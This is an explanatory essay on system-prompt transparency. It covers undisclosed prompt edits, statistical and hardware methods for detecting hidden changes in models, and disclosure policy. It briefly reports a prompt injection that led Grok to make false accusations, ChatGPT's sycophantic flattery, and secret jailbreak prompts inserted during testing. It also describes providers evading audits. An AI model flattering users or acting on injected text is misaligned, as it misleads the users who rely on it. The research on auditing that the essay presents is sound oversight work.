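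In August, ChatGPT users noticed it swearing in ordinary conversations. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* cites the writer's own chat about a television series, similar reports from colleagues and two Reddit threads. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) notes that the swearing coincided with a switch to GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, and that OpenAI had not confirmed a cause. A new model, a new line in the prompt or both could have caused it, and these few anecdotes do not establish how much more often ChatGPT swore. Grok had another scandal that month, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) traces it to inflammatory text in users' profiles, not to an edit by xAI.

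### Detecting a change by repeating questions

Companies that build on a model usually monitor how often their requests fail, but this doesn't catch an unannounced edit because the model still returns fluent replies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how, in March 2023, developers using GPT-4 noticed changes in its coding style and in how it followed instructions, though OpenAI had announced no update and no alarm had gone off. According to the paper, such changes usually take between a day and several weeks to detect. It recommends monitoring the distribution of features such as the replies' length or their similarity to earlier ones.

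An outsider can do this with a fixed list of questions. The tester asks them at regular intervals, with the same settings and in a new conversation each time, and counts how many replies show some behavior. If p₁ is the rate before a suspected edit and p₂ the rate after, the number of replies needed on each side is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. For 5% significance it is 1.96, which means that the test wrongly reports a change in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The other term, z₂, sets the power, the chance of noticing a real change of the stated size. For 80% power it is 0.84. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%:

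n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The tester therefore needs about 200 replies before the edit and 200 after it. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Rate before | Rate after | Replies needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 40% | about 30 |

The Claude Code limit was near the top of this table. The May 2025 edit to Grok would have been at the bottom or below it, because a bot that brings up South Africa when asked about baseball stands out after a few replies.

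The formula assumes that each reply is an independent observation, so asking many questions a few times each is better than asking one question 200 times. Testing every day at 5% significance also produces about 18 false alarms a year, on average, when nothing has changed. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm in a year near 5% requires a far stricter threshold. At that threshold, detecting the same rise from 10% to 20% takes about 540 replies on each side.

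Replies from before the edit are the hardest evidence to obtain, because a tester who starts after reading about a problem has nothing to compare with unless someone happened to ask suitable questions earlier. It is also hard to know in advance what to ask. For example, nobody watching Grok in early May 2025 had a reason to count mentions of South Africa in its replies about sports.

A more general alarm avoids the need to guess the topic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in return, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers take several samples at two times and average the value for each token. Their measure of change is the average gap between the two sets:

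S = (1/k) Σ |ā₁(t) − ā₂(t)|

The sum runs over the k tokens seen in either set, and ā₁(t) and ā₂(t) are the averages for token t. To judge whether S is unusually large, the test pools the samples from both times, repeatedly splits them at random, and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the real one. Checking hourly costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods tested.

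Researchers monitored 189 API endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. When they asked some of the providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, so no one has confirmed what those changes were. The method can't distinguish a new system prompt from new weights or a different type of chip. Only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned the probabilities the method requires.

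Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around that limit with questions for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among tokens, as low as possible. Each token's score is divided by the temperature before being converted to a probability, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time. If an edit to the system prompt raises one score by 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the ratio of their probabilities becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. A question with one clear favorite would give the same answer before and after the edit.

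The researchers find such questions by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. This took under 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints they tried. The method uses only the reply text and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

Both papers list system prompt changes among the things they aim to detect and cite the Grok incidents as a reason for monitoring, but their controlled tests altered the models' weights instead. An extra line in the prompt would probably shift the scores detectably, since the model computes them from the whole context, but the size of that effect has yet to be measured. A monitor also has to test the right product. Grok's bot on X has its own prompt, and Anthropic says the three Claude Code faults did not affect its API, so even a perfect API monitor would have raised no alarm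 throughout April.

When software runs on the user's own computer, an outsider may be able to detect prompt changes without statistics. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the instructions visible at runtime in two versions of the program and finds that the system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. Thereallo found the altered apostrophes by examining a local installation in a similar way. A program that compares the texts character by character would catch the altered apostrophes, which a person comparing them by eye would miss.

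### Quick edits and public logs

Companies have a good reason to edit prompts quickly when a deployed model behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. While it rolled back the model, it added an instruction to the system prompt to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Waiting for an announcement or a long round of tests would have left users with the flattery for longer. In February 2025, Grok 3 responded that Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI added a line to the system prompt to stop the model from commenting on who deserves to be executed while the company looked for the cause.

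Some edits also depend on secrecy. A marker for catching resellers stops working once they know about it, and publishing the exact wording of a new safety rule may help people get around it. Announcing every minor edit would also make the important ones harder to notice.

A company that changes a prompt without notice can still publish the new text an hour or a week later, as software companies often do with the details of security flaws. When OpenAI edited its prompt without announcing it, outsiders extracted the old and new versions, noticed that a phrase about matching the user's "vibe" had disappeared, and suspected that the phrase had caused the flattery. Willison (2025) later added that, according to OpenAI, the phrase was not the cause and the prompt edit was only a temporary measure. A dated entry with one sentence of explanation would have prevented the mistake.

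A log also lets more people test changes. According to the statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's evaluations of that model and its trials with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was off. Claude Code's length limit also passed its tests. If Anthropic had published the line on April 16, programmers who noticed worse results could have tried the same task with and without it. Instead, they could report only that the product seemed worse, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from the normal variation in feedback.

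Announcing a change does not guarantee a quick correction. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort of March 4 in a message inside the product and let users change it back, yet the new default lasted 34 days. The company removed the undisclosed length limit after four days. The announcement did let users object to the specific change, and Anthropic restored the higher setting because they said they preferred it.

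On balance, the case for a log is strong, with delayed publication for edits that would fail if people knew about them. The extra work would be small. Anthropic already keeps a public change log for Claude Code, with entries as minor as a faster mode on one cloud platform, and could list system prompt edits there too. Its dated prompts for the Claude apps come close to a log but usually lack reasons for the changes.

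A useful changelog entry would give the time of the edit, the product and models affected, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and the tests the company ran. It would also need to record the text the model receives. In July 2025, xAI's public repository contained the prompt xAI meant to use, but other code added the retired instructions to the text the model received. A log of the assembled prompts sent to the model would have included those instructions from 11 p.m. on July 7.

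## What publication discloses and what it leaves out

Anthropic's archive is the closest thing to such a log for a chat assistant, but it leaves out a lot. According to the notice Anthropic added in autumn 2026, the published text is only one version, "used in some chats with web search turned off". In March, Anthropic still described a single, periodically updated prompt, so readers could reasonably have assumed that every chat used the published text.

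The new notice is more candid, but it omits how many versions exist, how much they differ, and what share of chats gets the published one. The other versions may only add a paragraph on when to search, or they may contain rules of conduct that the published text lacks. Because of the word "some", even a user who has turned off web search cannot be sure of getting the published version.

### Layer by layer

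The core prompt is one part of the context among several, and the companies differ in which parts they make public:

| Part of the context | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Core prompt of the chat app | Anthropic (one version per model); xAI (apparently not updated since late 2025) | OpenAI; Anthropic's other versions |
| Prompt of the coding agent | OpenAI (Codex) | Anthropic (Claude Code) |
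| Tool definitions | OpenAI (Codex only) | Anthropic |
| Reminders added during a session | OpenAI (Codex only) | Anthropic, which gives their names but not their text |
| Text the developer adds to API requests | xAI | OpenAI, if it adds any |
| Operators' own prompts | Up to each operator | Most of them |

The entries for Codex may be incomplete, because its public code shows only what the program on the user's computer sends. OpenAI's servers might add a system message, which would outrank that text, but the code cannot show whether they do.

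Tool definitions are probably the largest omission from Anthropic's archive, and they account for much of why leaked Claude prompts average 6.6 times the length of published ones. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list its tools with an exact copy of each description, and it named 23. He considers these descriptions arguably more important than the published prompt for anyone who wants to get the most out of the app. They may also affect Claude's behavior in ways a user might want to know about. Two of the tools are called "recommend_claude_apps" and "suggest_connectors", and judging by the names, their definitions specify when Claude should bring up other Anthropic products or outside services.

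Anthropic also states that its prompt updates do not apply to the API. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, presumes in a footnote that the API gives the model no system prompt at all, though Anthropic does not say so outright (*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A customer of a bank whose assistant runs on Claude therefore learns almost nothing from Anthropic's archive, because the prompt that matters to that customer is the bank's.

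Chan's March 2026 brief still lists xAI among the companies that provide their prompts, with texts for Grok 4's API, its chat assistant and its bot on X. But xAI had apparently stopped updating the public files, so readers could not tell whether they were still correct.

### What a complete text would not show

Even if a company published every word its model receives, readers could still misjudge what each line does. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, write 3,000 imaginary book reviews under each of three system prompts. The second and third prompts added a line to the end of the first. Each line said to ignore what followed, then described the model as the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" or the "brightest and happiest". A program scored the sentiment of each review from −1 to +1. The average fell from 0.584 under the original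 prompt to 0.420 with the sad line and 0.480 with the happy one. The order to ignore the description makes these prompts unusual, but few readers would have predicted that the happy line would make the reviews less positive.

Research on system prompts offers little help with such predictions. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) collected claims about what system prompts achieve from 287 papers published between 2022 and 2025. The claims often conflict. Some papers find that longer and more specific prompts work best, while others favor short ones. Some treat personas as a dependable way to adapt a model, while another concludes that their effect "might largely be random". The review did not pool measurements, so some of the conflict may reflect real differences between the models the papers tested. If so, someone reading a prompt would still struggle to predict its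 effect, because the same line could work in one assistant and fail in another.

A published prompt also leaves out the dispositions the model learned in training. If a company's prompt has no rules on political questions, the company may have no policy on them, or it may have trained the policy into the model. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution partly fill this gap by describing intended behavior, but they do not show how far the training succeeded.

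A published text also does not show who received it. Someone who complains about a reply from late October 2026 would need to know whether that chat ran on the text from before or after the October 30 edit, and on which of the versions then in use. A dated archive narrows this down but cannot settle it. Attaching a version number to each conversation in the app would.

### Testing replies against the published prompt

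A published system prompt is a company's claim about its product, and the product may not match it, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Outsiders can test the claim by comparing replies.

Dima and colleagues used a standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on their book reviews. It looks for the point where two sets of scores differ most:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of reviews in each set that score x or lower. With n reviews in each set, chance produces a D above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) in 5% of cases. For 3,000 reviews in each set, that threshold is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The probabilities that Dima and colleagues report imply a gap of about 14 points between the original prompt and either altered one. With 100 reviews in each set, the threshold would be 19 points and the test would probably have missed the change. Reading individual reviews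 would not have revealed it either, since even a review that the model wrote under the sad line ends with five stars out of five.

This shows that two sets of replies differ. To check a particular published prompt, a tester also needs replies from the same model that are known to come from that prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, obtain them by running their own copy of the model:

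1. Send the service a question and keep its reply.
2. Put the same question to the local copy 100 times, with the settings and prompt that the service is supposed to use.
3. Score every reply by how surprising the local copy finds it. The score is based on where each token stood in the copy's list of likeliest next tokens.
4. Work out what fraction of the local replies score lower than the service's reply.
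5. Repeat this for 100 questions and test whether the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same prompt, its reply is one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the service has added a hidden prompt, its replies will tend to look unusual to the local copy, and the fractions will bunch together. The test measures the bunching with this formula, in which n is the number of questions and r₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest fraction:

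ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

With only four questions, evenly spread fractions would be near 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Fractions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02, well below the 5% threshold of roughly 0.46, while fractions of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97 give 0.87, well above it.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, after secretly adding one of three jailbreak prompts (texts meant to make a model drop its rules) to some of the requests. As the share of affected requests varied from none to all, the test detected the hidden prompt 86% to 90% of the time on average. The practical ceiling is about 90%, the score of a test that always catches a prompt present in at least a tenth of requests and never catches a rarer one. An earlier method, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), scored between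 75% and 82%.

Unlike a jailbreak prompt, which changes almost every reply, most lines in a real system prompt affect only some replies. A rule about elections affects only replies about elections, so a test of a hundred everyday questions could easily miss it. To find such a rule, the tester has to suspect its subject first.

Something other than the prompt may also cause an alarm. Zhu and colleagues' test flagged Llama 3.2 3B from two commercial providers in 96% and 99% of trials. Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's own weights. Providers often compress models to save money, which is enough to change the replies. In one case the older method raised an alarm mainly because a provider's replies lacked a leading space. A dishonest provider might also recognize a test and send it to an unaltered model.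 Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user questions to make tests harder to recognize, but they have not tried the method against a provider who knows how it works.

For the assistants discussed here, the test's most serious limit is that it requires a local copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic can run Claude privately. A tester could instead use Claude's API with the published prompt, but the app adds tool definitions and other blocks, so the test would report a mismatch even if the app used the published prompt word for word.

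A more modest check would measure the effect of one distinctive line. Suppose a certain kind of reply appears through the API 80% of the time with the line and 5% without it. If the app produces that reply 78% of the time, it very probably has the line or something equivalent. This kind of evidence can confirm lines that the tester knows about but can't rule out others.

### Proof from the hardware

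Hardware attestation lets users check what software a company is running without relying on the assistant's replies. The company runs its software inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a region of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. As the software loads, the chip computes a measurement of it, typically a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the input changes. When a user's program connects, it sends a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's program checks the signature, confirms that the random number is its own (which rules out an old report), and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

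To apply this to a system prompt, the company would load the prompt as part of the measured software and publish its text. Anyone could then compute the expected fingerprint. Even an altered apostrophe, like the ones in Claude Code, would produce a mismatch. The company would have to publish a new fingerprint for every honest edit, so attestation would also create a change log.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is benign. The expected measurement is useful only if independent people have audited the source and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. If an enclave had measured only Grok's prompt file in July 2025, its reports would have remained valid while other code added the retired instructions. The measurement therefore has to cover the software that assembles the whole context. *Making AI-Assisted Grant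 Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on how well the enclave is built, on an up-to-date list of approved values, and on trust in the chip maker.

Attestation might still help where a company refuses to publish. An auditor could read the prompt in confidence and release only its fingerprint, which would let users check that the audited prompt was the one in use. *AEX* (2026) proposes a lighter method, in which an API would return a signed record with each reply. The record would link the reply to the request and distinguish unauthorized changes to the request from rewriting that the parties had accepted. Users could present it as evidence in a dispute. But a signature only shows who vouches for a record, and a company could sign an incomplete one.

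### Reasons to publish, and reasons not to

The main reason to publish system prompts is accountability. In February 2025, users could quote the line that shielded Musk and Trump because Grok's prompt was open to them. Publication is better at exposing careless and unauthorized edits than deliberate concealment, since a company with something to hide would put it in an unpublished block or train it into the model. But publication still gives outsiders a text to hold the company to, and publishing one prompt while running another is harder to excuse than publishing nothing.

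Publication also makes research possible. Murray and colleagues could repeat their searches on Claude with its production prompt only because Anthropic had published that prompt. If companies published more of the context, such tests would better match the conditions of the real product.

The third argument is that people will use a product better if they know its instructions. Willison reads Claude's prompts as an unofficial manual. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that Anthropic cited public understanding as a benefit when it opened the archive in 2024, and that outside experts also saw an attempt to gain an edge over OpenAI. Few users will read 22,000 characters of instructions, but the rest can still benefit from reports by journalists and programmers who do.

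The usual worry about publishing a system prompt is that someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for gaps in it. The common reply is that prompts leak anyway, and *Prompt Governance?* gathers studies that report high success rates for extracting them from many models. The same review also cites defenses that cut leakage considerably, and leaks arrive late and unconfirmed, so secrecy may give a company some time. A company could measure how much protection secrecy provides by giving the prompt to half of its testers and comparing how often each half gets past the rules. If the difference were large, it could withhold the wording of a few rules, say that it was doing so, and publish the rest.

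Copying is a weaker objection to publication for large developers, because a prompt such as Claude's largely corrects the habits of one model, and prompts often transfer poorly to others. Copying does happen, as the shared text in CodeBuddy and Cline shows, and the objection is stronger for a small operator whose whole product is a well-written prompt on someone else's model.

Operators have a separate claim to confidentiality. A bank's prompt may contain the limit up to which the assistant can waive a fee, or instructions for spotting fraud, and the company that made the model should not publish them. This does not justify secrecy for every line. An operator could withhold a fee limit and still publish an instruction that limits what customers can learn about their own rights, like the one in WhatsApp's hidden notes against mentioning regulators. Because prompts leak so often, they should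 not contain details that would do real damage if exposed.

### What users say they want

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, published in April 2026, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts. They first sorted 1,309 prompts, most for custom GPTs, into seven topics, including role, communication style, safety and response quality. In the survey, they explained system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI. Participants then rated sample prompts, weighed benefits against risks, and chose from chat window mock-ups to show when and how they would like to see the instructions.

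Of the respondents, 43% knew that such instructions existed, 45% had suspected something similar, and only 12% had been unaware of them. Some transparency was definitely wanted by 68%, while 21% wanted it in certain situations and 11% did not want it. The figure of 89% in favor combines the first two of these groups. The situations people mentioned included legal, medical and financial advice, and refusals of requests that seemed innocent.

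Most participants also thought there were valid objections to publishing prompts. Security risk was a valid objection for 73% of them, potential misuse for 57%, and political exploitation for 40%. They were less sympathetic to companies that wanted to protect their brand or avoid legal liability.

People differed more over the form of disclosure. The full text was the most popular choice at 27%, followed by a summary of the whole prompt at 23%. For disclosure on a settings page, where users go looking for details, the share choosing the full text rose to 47%. About 60% wanted information at first use, and 55% wanted it when the system changed. Companies have made such changes without notice. Those who wanted to see only certain topics most often picked compliance and safety, closely followed by response quality. A company that published everything except its safety rules would therefore withhold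 part of what this group most often wanted to see.

Nearly as many people wanted control (79%) as wanted transparency, but only 8% wanted to edit the prompt freely. More preferred to set preferences or choose among ready-made options. Several said they lacked the expertise to write instructions themselves.

With 109 participants, the 89% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which hardly affects the conclusion and matters less than who took part and how they were asked. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and 44% used it at least daily. They answered just after reading an explanation of system prompts, and supporting transparency required nothing further of them. The survey is good evidence that people like these dislike the idea of hidden instructions, but it does not show how many of them would open a page of prompts if an app offered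 one.

### What governments ask for

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh searched for policy documents that deal with system prompts and found eight. Several advise public bodies. The British government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, recommends "document[ing] information about models, data sets and system prompts". A Singaporean draft from June 2025 proposes testing how prompts affect whether systems disclose data or block harmless content. In a trial of AI for assessing procurement applications, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency committed to using "change controls for its AI material (models, prompts and data sets)", which is similar to keeping a log of edits, though only for the agency's own system.

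Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, limits US federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor can show neutrality "through disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation", so it can disclose other documentation instead of the system prompt.

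The detailed rules followed on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. System prompts appear only in a second, optional list for agencies that decide they need more. That list includes "System-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model", especially those about uncertain or contradictory information. It also includes "customizable system instructions that are additive to a base model's system prompts" and prompts that a reseller has added to another company's model.

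In the United States, a vendor has to hand over its prompt only if an agency asks, and the prompt goes to the agency, not the public. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the Office extends it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* refers to governments that require vendors to disclose their prompts, which is too strong a description of the US rule.

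In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues object that the memo leaves prompts out of its section on evaluations, as if reading the text were enough. They warn that this can create a "false sense of control". The memo's wording supports this criticism, but its optional list lets an agency request both the prompt and the results of bias tests. A March 2026 article in Lawfare criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts. The second criticism is somewhat overstated, because Vought tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026), from May, cites the memo as a basis for the department's own purchasing rules.

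The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls for more disclosure, though from fewer companies. Its section on system prompts applies to models with systemic risk, a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt". The code defines this as "instructions, guidelines, and contextual information provided to a model before a user interaction begins". Read literally, the definition would cover tool definitions, but not reminders that a company adds halfway through a chat.

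The code refers to "the" system prompt, although one model may be used with many. Chan argues that a signatory must submit the prompts of all its own products that use the model, because the AI Office could not otherwise judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Chan's example is Grok 4, whose chat prompt included an instruction to take a nonpartisan viewpoint on certain political questions, while its API prompt did not. A company could object that the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is, by its own terms, relevant only to providers of models "and not AI systems", and that an app is a system. Chan answers that signatories also agree to consider the software they build a model into. Chan does not think signatories must submit outside operators' prompts, which they cannot foresee.

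The code is also open to interpretation on whether a signatory must report later edits. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh note that it does not require version numbers, change logs or a new evaluation when a prompt changes. Chan infers from the definition that a submitted prompt must match the one in use. The question has become more pressing because the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying law on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

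Chan suggests that the AI Office could check a submitted prompt by asking the company whether the text is current, requesting records of the procedures that prevent unauthorized edits, or comparing the text with prompts that outsiders have extracted. The last method would rely on the same unconfirmed leaks that are available to the public.
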